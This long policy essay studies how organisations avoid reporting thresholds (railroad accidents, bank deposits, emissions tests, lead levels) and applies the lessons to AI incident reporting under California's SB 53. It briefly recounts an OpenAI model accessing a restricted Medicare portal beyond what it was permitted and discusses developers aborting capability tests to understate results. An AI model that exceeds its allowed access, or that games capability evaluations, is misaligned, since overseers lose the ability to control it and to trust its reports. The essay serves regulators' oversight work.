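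Banks also have to report deposits that look designed to avoid the threshold, so the rule against splitting depends on someone judging the customer's intent from a pattern. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax authority, found that in 91% of 278 investigations, the people whose money the government pursued had earned it legally. They included jewellers, restaurant owners and scrap metal dealers. Agents generally seized money based on the pattern of deposits and spoke to the owner afterwards.

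The law forbids splitting deposits even when the money was legally earned. But in 54 cases owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping their transactions at or under $10,000, and in most of these cases the auditors found no evidence that agents had looked into the explanations. The tax authority narrowed its policy in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners to apply for their money back. Investigators have good reason to ask questions when figures repeatedly fall just below a threshold, but that pattern alone is a poor basis for a penalty.

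Adding transactions together also causes problems. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), some banks found the rules for this unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people did not help them.

### The 1989 railroad audit

The clearest evidence on low estimates comes from GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), an audit of reports to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety. In 1987, a railroad had to report any train accident that did more than $5,200 of damage to its equipment and track. At five railroads, auditors checked accidents that the companies had recorded but not reported against later repair records. They also checked the damage figures for reported accidents.

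| Railroad | Unreported accidents checked | Should have been reported | Reported damage understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 480 | 40 | 56% |
| CSX | 21 | 9 | 69% |
| Amtrak | 11 | 3 | 49% |
| Chicago and North Western | 20 | 0 | 4% |
| Total | 532 | 52 | 52% |

The fifth railroad, a small regional company, did not have good enough records to check.

About 10% of the unreported accidents should have been in the FRA's database. That figure understates the problem, because most of the other 90% were minor. Union Pacific's Illinois and Kansas divisions reported 51 accidents and left out 40 others that were over the threshold, or 44% of their reportable accidents.

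The 52% understatement of damage comes from 171 reported accidents, for which the railroads reported $6.8 million in damage and later records showed $10.3 million. The $3.5 million difference is 52% of the reported figure, or about a third of the later one.

Accidents were underreported mostly because railroads relied on early damage estimates. Suppose a supervisor at a derailment estimates the damage to a freight car at $4,800. Two days later, the repair shop finds a bent axle and raises the estimate to $7,300. The safety office has up to 60 days to report, but it files the supervisor's figure without asking the shop. CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak worked in roughly this way, although better estimates were generally available within a day or two. At CSX, divisions did not always have to tell safety officers about minor rail yard accidents unless the first estimate exceeded $5,200, so the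 officers might never hear of an accident whose damage was initially underestimated. Union Pacific had also misplaced several accident reports.

The Chicago and North Western railroad reported its accidents accurately because it waited for a shop's repair estimates. Its final internal report was due 20 days after an accident, which gave it time to move damaged equipment to a shop and price the repairs. Its safety office then replaced the first estimates with the shop's. Six accidents that had been estimated below the threshold at the scene turned out to be above it, and the railroad reported them.

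Waiting before reporting worked less well for injuries. Railroads also had to estimate how many working days injured employees would lose, and the FRA did not require them to correct the estimates later. Chicago and North Western updated its injury records after about 15 days, but it still reported 721 lost days for 37 injuries. The true number was 2,323, which is 222% higher than reported, while the company's damage figures were only 4% too low. Repair shops can price a broken freight car within three weeks, but nobody can know by then how long a back injury will last. This suggests that updating once helps only if the loss is complete by the time of the update.

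The audit does not prove that any railroad lied. GAO blamed the lack of procedures for collecting current information, and CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak accepted its findings. But most of the errors ran in one direction. Procedures may explain this without any dishonesty, because a high estimate requires someone to prepare and sign a report, while nobody looks again at a low one.

In 1987 the FRA checked 18% of the injury records at Conrail, a large freight railroad, and found 164 unreported injuries. It projected that the company should have reported 2,417 injuries instead of 1,644. The FRA attributed the shortfall partly to weak separation between the safety officers who reported injuries and the operations officers who competed for safety awards. This is evidence of a bad incentive, but not of deliberate false reporting.

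The audit also cast doubt on the industry's reported safety gains. Train accidents reported by US railroads fell from 3,906 in 1983 to 2,647 in 1987, and the FRA's head told Congress in 1987 that the previous three years had been the safest since the agency began overseeing railroads. Some of the fall was probably real improvement, but an agency that relies on the railroads' own reports cannot tell how much. GAO added that the FRA might send more inspectors to a railroad that reported honestly, because that railroad's record would look worse than its competitors'.

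The auditors covered about 5% of the accidents reported in 1987 and did not choose all the cases at random, so the percentages do not apply to the whole industry.

### A chemical plant that told its parent company but not the state

Etienne studied a French chemical plant that left two events unreported. In each, a stirrer failed inside a vessel and the reaction ran out of control. A catch tank and a filter contained nearly everything, so only a little toxic gas escaped. If those safeguards had also failed, the plant could have released a large amount.

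French law requires companies to report such events, and failing to do so is a crime. The managers knew the rules well. They recorded both events, reported them to the American parent company and asked an outside researcher for technical advice, but did not tell the inspectors. The plant had gone 15 years without a formal warning, and the inspectors considered it unusually open.

One of Etienne's explanations is that some staff were optimistic and saw the events as proof that the safety equipment worked. A company that thinks this way treats a near miss as a successful test, and may never consciously decide to hide anything. Another possible reason, on the model above, is that the penalty was small. The minimum fine was €1,500, and a court fined the oil company Total only €2,000 for failing to report a refinery spill.

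Other plants also want to judge an event before reporting it. Etienne asked the safety representatives of France's 240 most hazardous chemical plants what they would do after an incident, and 32% replied. Of those, 86.8% said they would first assess it internally and then decide whether to report it, 7.9% would report it immediately, and 5.3% would not report it. In practice, whether an event is reported seems to depend heavily on how visible it is. Of 135 chemical industry events in the French national database for 2006, outsiders had very likely noticed 108, for example because of a fire or dead fish in a river.

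### How this applies to AI

An AI developer could respond to a threshold in any of these ways, but the public record of 2026 contains much stronger evidence for some than for others.

| Response | What it would look like at an AI developer | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Better containment, so that an escaped agent does less damage | No reliable count of incidents over time |
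| Staying small | Keeping a training run just under 10^26 operations | Most Claude models released in 2026 were under it, which Anthropic attributes to better algorithms |
| Splitting | Recording one attack by many agents as several incidents | No known case |
| Low estimates | Choosing a figure from the bottom of a wide range | In August, Anthropic was surer in public than in private that its research speed-up was below its threshold |
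| Relabelling | Describing an escape as part of a test | OpenAI declined to say whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control |
| Concealment | Failing to report an incident that the law covers | Not shown. California alleges that OpenAI left many incidents unpublished, but the law may not have required reports of them |

None of these cases establishes that a developer chose a number or label to avoid a duty, and Anthropic did declare its threshold met in November.

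The best-documented late disclosure concerns an OpenAI model that entered a restricted part of a government website for Medicare statistics on June 18, 2026, while researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and said that the company had taken too long.

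Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Albanese both say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records, but differ on what else it did. OpenAI says that it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says that it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays on the government's side too, in officials' emails and texts.

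The 84 days are counted from the event, not from its discovery. They could reflect poor monitoring, a slow investigation or a decision to wait, and we can't tell which from the two dates alone. The case shows how long a government can wait to hear about an event that falls below a threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion. It is not evidence of avoiding that threshold, because on the agreed facts the harm was far below it.

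A railroad's safety office could get a better estimate of accident damage by calling its own repair shop. An AI developer has to ask victims and insurers, whose figures could increase its legal exposure. SB 53 does not require it to ask, so it may prefer not to.

The railroads had up to 60 days to produce a figure and could have had a sound one in two days. A developer in New York or Illinois will have 72 hours, but the losses from a large cyberattack may keep growing for months, more like the cost of the railroads' injuries than that of their damaged freight cars. First estimates will therefore probably be far too low, even if everyone is honest.

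SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Suppose that reporting a billion-dollar incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits, postponed releases and lost customers. On the model above, a single fine would not outweigh that cost even if detection were certain, though other consequences of hiding the incident, such as claims by investors, might. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, has more to lose both from reporting an incident and from filing a false report.

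### Remedies

**An AI law should state how large a change in a damage estimate requires an updated report.** The FRA already required railroads to correct a damage report when the difference was "significant", but did not define the word. An Amtrak official took it to mean more than $10,000, and a CSX official took it to mean more than $1,000. Amtrak corrected one of 13 reports that met its own definition, and CSX corrected none of 18. An AI law could, for example, require an update for any change of more than 10% and any change that moves the estimate across a threshold. It should also require several updates over a year, since a single update after three weeks would miss most of a loss that is still growing.

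**Internal controls.** Before 1989, Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) inspectors could cite a railroad for each wrong report, with a penalty of up to $10,000, but not for the poor procedures behind the errors. GAO recommended changing this. A 1996 rule, summarised in the FRA's *Railroad Accident Reporting*, required railroads to adopt internal control procedures and to keep records of accidents and injuries too minor to report. The requirement still applies. The Belt Railway Company of Chicago's *49 CFR 225 Internal Control Plan Document* (2025) commits the company to complete and accurate reporting and makes the plan available to employees and to federal and state inspectors.

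The records of minor events may be the most useful part for AI. GAO found the 52 missing accidents only because the railroads had recorded accidents they did not report. An AI developer could keep a similar register of each estimate, its date, its basis and who made it. An inspector could then check a sample against victims' and insurers' figures, and look for unusually many estimates just below the threshold.

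Some evidence suggests that better procedures reduce underreporting. In 1987 the FRA found 27 unreported injuries at another railroad, Burlington Northern, which then connected its safety records to its compensation claims. A check in February 1988 found no further errors. CSX officials said that a similar weekly comparison had led them to report 5 to 10% more injuries. Both follow-ups were short, and CSX's figure was self-reported.

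The Federal Railroad Administration told Conrail that the staff who reported injuries should answer to officers who were not competing for safety awards. By the same reasoning, the person who estimates the harm from a model should not work for the team that wants to release it.

Besides penalising avoidance, a regulator can make reporting cheaper. In the opening example, cutting the cost of a report, C, from $20,000 to $2,000 would shrink the range in which avoidance pays from $40,000 above the threshold to $4,000 above it. Short confidential reports would lower the cost, provided that filing one did not automatically trigger the heaviest duties. If it did, organisations would still have an incentive to stay below the threshold, as Iowa's hog farms did.

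**Protection for staff who report.** A company's employees are the people most likely to know that an estimate is too low. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Internal Control Plans* requires each railroad's plan to include a policy against harassing or intimidating anyone to stop them from reporting an accident or injury. FindLaw's *FRA Responds to Railroad Intimidation Tactics* explains that the plan must also promise disciplinary action against violators.

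SB 53's protection is narrower because it covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency and reporting rules. An accountant who notices that a $950 million damage estimate leaves out a customer's $150 million loss is probably not covered, even though the correct figure could require the company to report the incident. Legislators could close this gap by protecting any employee or contractor who reports in good faith that an incident record or harm estimate is wrong.

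## Detecting reports that cluster around a threshold

An analyst with reports from hundreds of companies can look for avoidance without inspecting any company's files, because the distribution of true values rarely changes abruptly at a number that legislators happened to choose. Avoidance can leave an unusual number of reported values just on the favourable side of the threshold, which is called clustering (economists say bunching). It can also leave missing reports, meaning fewer reports just past the threshold than a smooth distribution would have.

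### Comparing expected and observed counts

Colombian officials may use quicker, less competitive procedures for purchases whose estimated value does not exceed a legal threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, measured how often officials adjust their estimates to qualify. Their procedure would work for other thresholds too:

1. Divide each value by the threshold that applied to it at the time, so that 1 always means "exactly at the threshold".
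2. Count the values in narrow bands. The Colombian study used bands 1% of the threshold wide, from half the threshold to one and a half times it. A value exactly at the threshold goes on the side where the rule puts it. Colombia allows the easier procedure at that value, whereas the US gas pipeline rule makes damage "of $122,000 or more" reportable, as PHMSA records.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, which avoidance may have distorted. The Colombian study left out everything from 5% below to 4% above.
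4. Use the curve to work out how many values the omitted bands would normally contain.
5. Compare those expected counts with the observed ones:

excess = Σ (n_j − c_j), over the omitted bands below the threshold

shortfall = Σ (c_j − n_j), over the omitted bands above it

Here n_j is the observed count in band j and c_j is the count the curve predicts. The curve is a polynomial, so the analyst has to choose how many bends to allow. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño hid one band at a time and chose the polynomial that best predicted the hidden counts.

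Suppose companies file a report on every accident, but damage of more than $150,000 also leads to an investigation. The curve predicts 42 accidents just below the threshold and 38 just above it.

| | Expected | Observed | Difference | Usual chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below $150,000 | 42 | 60 | 18 too many | 6.5 |
| Just above $150,000 | 38 | 20 | 18 too few | 6.2 |

The last column shows how much each count would usually vary by chance, which for independent events is about the square root of the expected number. Each difference is nearly three times that size, and chance alone would produce one that large in that direction only two or three times in 1,000.

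Using both counts together gives a stronger check. The curve puts 42 of the 80 accidents (52.5%) below the threshold, but 60 (75%) are there. The number below would usually vary by √(80 × 0.525 × 0.475), or about 4.5, so the 18 extra accidents are about four times the usual variation. The probability of an excess that large arising by chance is roughly 1 in 30,000.

The excess below the line equals the shortfall above it, as it would if companies had moved 18 accidents across the line, nearly half of those expected just above it. A larger shortfall would suggest that some accidents had disappeared from the records. A larger excess would mean that some cases came from elsewhere, such as big events that companies had split into small ones. In Colombia, the purchases missing between the lower of two thresholds and one and a half times that value accounted for only 31% of the excess below the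 threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for split purchases and found too few to explain the rest.

The check assumes that the accidents are independent and that the curve is right. A single railroad that wrote "$145,000" for every minor derailment could produce the whole excess. To allow for such dependence, the Colombian study calculated its margins of error by resampling whole agencies instead of individual purchases. It also tried 80 combinations of curve and omitted range. Its main estimate was 49,631 extra purchases just below the lower threshold, or 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below it. The alternative estimates ranged from 42,447 to 58,917.

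*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a paper on money laundering, states two assumptions behind this kind of estimate. The first is that people move values in one direction and only a limited distance. The second is that the distribution would otherwise be smooth enough to predict from values far from the threshold. Rounding breaks the second assumption, and New York's car inspections broke the distance limit in the first.

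### Rounding and the lead tests

People who estimate a cost tend to choose round numbers, and thresholds are often round numbers too. Suppose accident records show these counts at five exact figures:

| Reported damage | Accidents |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 66 |
| $140,000 | 26 |
| $150,000 | 61 |
| $160,000 | 22 |
| $200,000 | 48 |

People use multiples of $50,000 more than other multiples of $10,000, so some clustering at a $150,000 threshold is expected. The 61 accidents at $150,000 are well above the 26 and 22 on either side, but close to 57, the average of the counts at $100,000 and $200,000. Rounding would produce a count of about 61, while a count of 95 would need another explanation.

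The usual tests can't distinguish manipulation from rounding because they assume that, without manipulation, the distribution would be continuous. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) develops methods that drop this assumption and estimate manipulation in data where rounding is common. Rounding can also bias comparisons between cases on either side of a threshold. *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2011) uses simulations to show that this happens when the cases with rounded values differ from the others, and that the usual checks are poor at detecting it.

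Andarge and colleagues applied their methods to lead levels that US water systems reported from 2011 to 2020. Each system takes samples and calculates the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of the samples exceed. A system whose 90th percentile is above 0.005 milligrams per litre must keep testing frequently, and one above 0.015 must take costly corrective steps and notify the public.

According to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, about 3% of medium-sized water systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a lead level exactly at a federal threshold before 2016. Such reports almost vanished after water contamination in Flint, Michigan, led to a state of emergency that year. Those from small systems had been concentrated in Alabama, while those from medium-sized systems had come from across the country.

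Ordinary rounding should not stop because of a scandal in another state, so the timing supports the view that some systems had been choosing the number they reported. The timing doesn't show why they stopped, because the Environmental Protection Agency also issued guidance against questionable testing practices. The researchers do not allege deliberate fraud.

A clustering test also examines only the numbers that water systems report, so it can miss manipulation at an earlier stage. A system can get a low result without altering any figure by sampling homes unlikely to have lead pipes, and its results may still form a smooth distribution. *Threshold-based Regulations and Reporting Behavior*, an earlier paper by Andarge and colleagues, mentions anecdotal evidence of improper sampling.

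In Colombia, annual changes in the thresholds helped researchers distinguish rounding from manipulation. The thresholds rise every January with the minimum wage, by between 3.5% and 23%, while round numbers stay the same. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested each year's purchases against the previous year's threshold, the excess disappeared. They also tested purchases exempt from the thresholds. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value, showed no excess at the higher threshold. Some other exempt purchases showed a small spike exactly at the threshold, apparently because officials used it as a convenient figure. The researchers concluded that this habit could explain roughly a tenth of the main result.

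### Car inspections after New York tightened its limits

Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, studied emissions tests at private garages in and around New York City. On April 1, 2003, the state lowered its limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxide for older cars. One hydrocarbon limit fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams a mile, for example. The researchers compared each car's first reported test of the year in the three months before and after the change. For cars from model years 1983 to 1990, the results were:

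| Test result | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under both the old and new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Passes under the old limits only | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Fails under both | 14.7% | 15.0% |

The share of cars that should have failed under the new limits dropped by more than half. Cars from 1996 onwards, whose limits did not change, had a pass rate of 97.9% in both periods.

Repairs are unlikely to explain the shift because it appeared within the first hours of business on April 1, and mechanics could not have fixed so many cars at once. Owners also had little reason to repair a car in advance, since a retest after a repair was free. Owners of older cars did not rush to have them inspected in March either.

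Inspectors could easily change the result because they could abort the first test twice without telling the state. If they saw that a car was about to fail, they could stop the test, make temporary adjustments or substitute a cleaner car, and then report a pass. Pierce and Snyder cite earlier research showing that customers were more likely to return to garages that had passed their cars.

Most of the extra passing results were very low rather than just under the limit. This fits swapping in a clean car better than making small adjustments to a dirty one. Looking only for a spike just below the limit would have missed much of the manipulation. The sudden drop in results just above the limit was easier to see, and McCrary (2007) proposed a general test for such a break in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*.

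The same loophole could arise in tests of AI models. If a developer can stop a test when the model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, adjust the set-up and report only the last run, the reported scores will understate the model's ability. A rule can close the loophole by requiring developers to log every run, including aborted ones.

### Events that companies never report

The Colombian, water and car studies all had data from both sides of the threshold, because the agencies, water systems and garages had to record every value. But companies do not have to file events below a reporting threshold, so a regulator cannot see a cluster there and can only look for missing reports above it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted when the gas threshold was still $50,000 that pipeline data left out some releases because they did not meet the reporting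 criteria.

In the earlier example, the 60 accidents just below $150,000 would be missing from the data. The analyst would see only the 20 just above it and would have to estimate the expected number by extending the curve down from larger accidents. That estimate might be anywhere from 30 to 46, rather than a firm 38. If 46 is right, 20 is far below the expected count, but if 30 is right, chance would produce a count of 20 or fewer about one time in 30. Either way, the analyst could not tell whether companies had hidden accidents, chosen low estimates or limited the damage.

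Some events below the threshold appear in the records because companies must report gas leaks that kill or hospitalise people, whatever the damage. Companies have less reason to understate the cost of these leaks. An analyst could use the reports to judge the normal shape of the cost distribution, although leaks that hurt people may not resemble those that only damage property. Regulators can also deal with the missing data below the threshold in three more direct ways.

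An auditor can compare the estimates in files that a company did not report with the later bills, as GAO did at the railroads in 1989. If 5% of the unreported files should have been reported, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The auditor can find more of them with the same effort by concentrating on estimates just below the threshold. An independent measurement is better still. Pierce and Snyder report that Massachusetts retested cars and found substantially higher emissions than the garages had recorded, and that a covert audit in Salt Lake City caught nearly 10% of garages substituting one car for another.

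The auditor should also check whether a figure changes after it is reported. In Colombia, 46.2% of the purchases that officials had kept just below the higher threshold later rose above it, because the law allows a buyer to enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it.

**Collecting short, confidential reports on a lower tier of smaller events** would restore the missing side of the distribution. The threshold for this tier should be well below the upper one. The Colombian study needed data from half the threshold upwards, which for a $100 million threshold would mean collecting reports from $50 million upwards.

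If companies are avoiding a threshold, the shortage of reports just above it should move when the threshold does. When PHMSA raised the gas threshold from $50,000 to $122,000 in 2021, damage of $130,000 went from far above the threshold to just above it. Before the change, companies had no special reason to avoid that figure. Suppose they filed 40 reports a year before the change on damage up to 20% above the new threshold, adjusted for prices, and 25 a year afterwards. One year on each side would not be enough to rule out chance, since the difference of 15 is less than twice the usual variation of about 8. Three years on each side would give 120 against 75, a difference of 45, which is more than three times the usual variation of about 14.

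Rounding can still mislead an analyst when the threshold moves. PHMSA's threshold was $149,700 until June 2026 and then rose to $153,600, so an incident that an engineer estimated at $150,000 stopped being reportable. Reports at that common round figure would mostly disappear in July 2026 even if every company were honest.

No one appears to have published a clustering test on US pipeline reports, although the 2021 change would be a good case for one. For railroads, GAO's audit is better evidence than such a test would be, because the auditors saw the unreported accidents directly. The Federal Railroad Administration could test for clustering using accidents on both sides of the threshold if it collected the records that railroads keep of minor accidents.

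### How many AI reports the test would need

The number of reports needed depends on how much avoidance there is. The table gives the number of events whose true damage must exceed the threshold for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting avoidance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that event sizes follow the power law used earlier, with a = 1, and that companies move events below the threshold only if the damage is less than one and a half times the threshold.

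| Share of events in that range that companies move below the threshold | Events needed if the regulator sees only those above | Events needed if it also sees those down to three quarters of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 35 |
| A fifth | 660 | 230 |
| A tenth | 2,700 | 920 |

These are minimums, because an analyst with real data would not know a in advance and would have to allow for rounding. California's $1 billion threshold yields two reports a year in the earlier illustration, so it would take 50 years to collect 100. A $10 million threshold would yield 200 a year. A regulator could then detect very widespread avoidance within six months, but would need more than three years to detect companies hiding a fifth of the events near the threshold.

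The number of reports California has received is not yet public. Even a large number might be useless for this test, because SB 53 does not require incident reports to include a damage estimate. The Office of Emergency Services would have to ask for estimates before anyone could plot them.

With few reports, a test that finds no clustering is not evidence that companies are honest. Suppose the curve predicts 10 reports just above the threshold and 9 arrive. The true average could be anywhere from about 4 to 17, so more than half the expected reports might be missing. *RDD Equivalence*, a paper on tests of this kind, recommends deciding in advance how large a difference between the two sides of the threshold would be acceptable, then testing whether the data rule out a larger one. With only 9 reports, such a test would be inconclusive.

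Clustering around the training compute threshold would be even harder to detect from outside. Epoch AI's estimates are too imprecise to show a cluster just below 10^26 operations. To find one, a regulator would need developers to report the exact training compute of every large model, including those below the threshold.

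## Updating a threshold

A regulator may learn that inflation has eroded a threshold, or that companies are staying just below it, but lack the power to change it. Lawmakers decide who has that power when they write the rule. They can choose among five routes for updating the threshold, or combine them.

| Route | Speed | Predictability | Exposure to lobbying | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
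| Automatic formula | Yearly | High, because anyone can work out the next figure from public data | Low once the formula exists | The data series ends, an error compounds, or the formula preserves a level that was wrong from the start |
| Scheduled review with advice to lawmakers | A year or more, because lawmakers still have to act | The date is certain, the outcome is not | Companies can lobby the reviewers and then the lawmakers | Lawmakers ignore the advice, or the review leaves out the number that matters |
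| Rule-making by an agency | Months to several years | Moderate, because the agency publishes a proposal and takes comments | Moderate, and mostly on the public record | The agency has the power and does not use it |
| New statute | Weeks under pressure, otherwise no schedule | Low | High | Lawmakers weaken other parts of the rule in the same deal |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | The date is certain, the replacement is not | Highest just before the date | The rule lapses, or lawmakers renew it without looking at it |

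Past cases support several of these entries. The Treasury has been able to change the general $10,000 threshold for cash reports by regulation for more than 50 years, but it has never done so. California's legislators cut SB 53's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 in about two months, though over the same period they narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report.

An expiry date works better if it applies only to the threshold figure and leaves the duty in force. Suppose a law's $1 billion threshold falls to $100 million in 2030 unless the legislature sets another figure. Companies would then have a reason to bring lawmakers evidence for a figure above $100 million. If the whole duty expired instead, companies that disliked it would only have to block a vote to renew it.

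Lawmakers often include no way to update a threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) give three reasons in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the experts who advised California's governor: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and state agencies may lack the knowledge to choose a new figure. Updating by formula addresses all three concerns, but it requires a published measure of the quantity that is changing, like the price indices governments publish every month. There is no official index of how much computation a given ability requires, and the best estimates of how fast that amount falls range from not at all to 50-fold a year.

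### The railroad formula

The US railroad accident threshold has the longest useful history of indexing. The figures through 2014 come from the Federal Railroad Administration's list, *Railroad Equipment Accident/Incident Reporting Threshold*, and the later ones come from the agency's notices.

| Years | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1974 | $750 | No change for 18 years |
| 1975–1990 | $1,750, rising to $5,700 | An increase every two years |
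| 1991–1996 | $6,300 | No change; the agency adopted a new method in 1996 |
| 1997–2001 | $6,500, then $6,600 | Small increases |
| 2002–2005 | $6,700 | No change after the wage data ended |
| 2006 | $7,700 | New wage data |
| 2007–2014 | $8,200, rising to $10,500 | Yearly increases under a faulty formula |
| 2015–2016 | $10,500 | The agency chose not to raise it |
| 2017–2018 | $10,700 | One increase |
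| 2026 | $12,600 | Corrected formula |

PHMSA adjusts its gas pipeline threshold by consumer prices. The railroad formula follows the cost of repairing trains and track:

T_new = T_prior × [1 + 0.4 × (W_new − W_prior) / W_prior + 0.6 × (E_new − E_prior) / E_prior]

- **T** is the threshold.
- **W** is the average hourly wage of railroad maintenance workers.
- **E** is a government index of railroad equipment prices.
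- **0.4 and 0.6** are the weights given to wages and equipment.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Monetary Threshold Notice* (2025) gives the inputs for 2026. The average wage rose from $39.11 to $40.98, or 4.8%, and the equipment index from 216.17 to 216.37, or 0.1%. The 2025 threshold was $12,400, so:

$12,400 × [1 + 0.4 × 0.0478 + 0.6 × 0.0009] = $12,644

The agency rounds to the nearest $100, which gives $12,600. The choice of index matters a great deal in a year like this one, when indexing to wages alone would have added about $590 to the threshold and indexing to equipment prices alone about $11.

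### When the data ran out

In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting the railroad wage data that the formula used. The threshold then stayed at $6,700 from 2002 to 2005. In December 2005 the agency switched to wage data from the Surface Transportation Board and raised the threshold to $7,700 for 2006. A derailment that did $7,000 of damage was reportable on December 31, 2005, but not the next day. Spread over four years, the same 15% increase would have been about 3.5% a year.

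*Revision of Method for Calculating Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents*, the 2005 Federal Railroad Administration rule that made the switch, explains that the agency indexes the threshold to keep accident counts comparable across years. Each year's count should include accidents above the same real amount of damage. Saving railroads paperwork was not the stated purpose.

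The agency also departed from its formula. In the spring of 2014 railroads paid workers a lump sum of back wages under new labour contracts, which made wages look unusually high. The formula would have raised the threshold to $10,900 for 2015, but the agency kept it at $10,500. It did the same for 2016 because costs had barely changed. The Association of American Railroads complained in November 2016 that leaving the figure alone made the accident statistics less useful. Both decisions had sensible reasons, but they show that having a formula does not guarantee automatic updates.

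### The 2019 proposal

The formula also miscalculated equipment price changes. The agency used a true percentage change for wages, but for equipment it divided the change in index points by 100, the index's value in 1982. By 2018 the index was above 200, so the formula counted equipment price rises at about twice their real size.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Adjustment of Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (2013) raised the threshold from $9,900 to $10,500. The equipment index had risen by 5.7 points, from 191.5 to 197.2, but the formula treated this as a 5.7% increase when it was 3.0%. With the correct percentage, the threshold would have been $10,300.

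In May 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed to correct the percentage, to use a full year of data instead of one quarter, and to announce each new figure on its website instead of issuing a rule every year. It adopted all three changes in *Revision of Method for Calculating Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (2020), which took effect in January 2021. The railroads did not object to the new calculation but asked for a fixed web page and a fixed date, and the agency promised a notice by November 30 each year.

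The correction took seven years from December 2013, when the agency first announced plans to revise the method, even though nobody contested it and it cost the whole industry about $20,000 a year.

The agency estimated that the corrected formula would produce about 140 more accident reports a year, or 7.5% of the usual total. That is probably too high, because the agency compared the corrected formula with the threshold that strict use of the old one would have produced. In 2018 that threshold was $11,400, but the published one was $10,700. The corrected formula would have given $10,300, which is $400 below the published threshold. At the agency's rate of 8 accidents for every $100 of threshold, that difference would add about 32 reports a year.

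The new rule did not remove that $400. Each year's threshold is still the previous year's multiplied by the change in costs, so past errors stay in it. The agency had described an alternative that avoids this, in which every year's figure is calculated directly from a base year:

T_year = T_base × P_year / P_base

Here P is a single index that combines wages and equipment. With 2006 as the base, the threshold for 2018 would have been $7,700 × 130.6 / 100, or about $10,100. A mistake in one year's data would affect only that year. The agency kept the year-on-year method without giving its reasons.

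### Comparing counts across a change

An analyst who plots reported accidents from 2005 to 2006 will see some of them vanish when the threshold jumps. The remedy is to choose one real amount of damage and ignore every accident below it, in all years. The amount has to be high enough that railroads had to report every accident above it throughout the period:

R = the largest value of T_year / P_year

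The combined index from the 2019 proposal, set to 1 in 2006, makes this easy to apply to 2006–2018:

| Year | Published threshold | Index | Threshold in 2006 prices | Count only accidents above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $7,700 | 1.000 | $7,700 | $8,540 |
| 2010 | $9,200 | 1.101 | $8,360 | $9,400 |
| 2014 | $10,500 | 1.230 | $8,540 | $10,500 |
| 2018 | $10,700 | 1.306 | $8,190 | $11,150 |

The real threshold was highest in 2014, at about $8,540 in 2006 prices, so that is the amount to use for every year. Using it means discarding about 36 accidents from 2018, or 8 for every $100 added to that year's real threshold. The table also shows that the faulty formula had raised the real threshold by 11% in eight years, so a fall in the accident count over that period would have been partly due to the formula.

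This method works only for a change in the number. If the agency changes which costs count, as PHMSA did when it stopped counting lost gas, deflating the totals does not help unless each report lists its costs separately. The analyst should then treat the years before and after the change as two series, and join them only if at least one year can be counted both ways.

An AI regulator could not do any of this with California's reports, which do not have to include a damage estimate. If legislators lowered the $1 billion threshold in 2028, nobody could tell how much of any later rise in reports came from the change.

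### Who can change the AI numbers

California uses scheduled review. The California Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year after that. It took public comments until June 1, 2026. The department reviews three definitions, each with its own aim:

- "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
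- "Frontier developer" should apply to companies that are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to those with ample resources.

It must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested parties, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Most of these factors favour a threshold based on something countable, such as compute or revenue. The list does not include how dangerous models below the threshold have become.

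Even so, the department has a strong reason to recommend a change this year. The Legislature wanted the definition to cover "the frontier", but it leaves out some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 because they were below the compute threshold.

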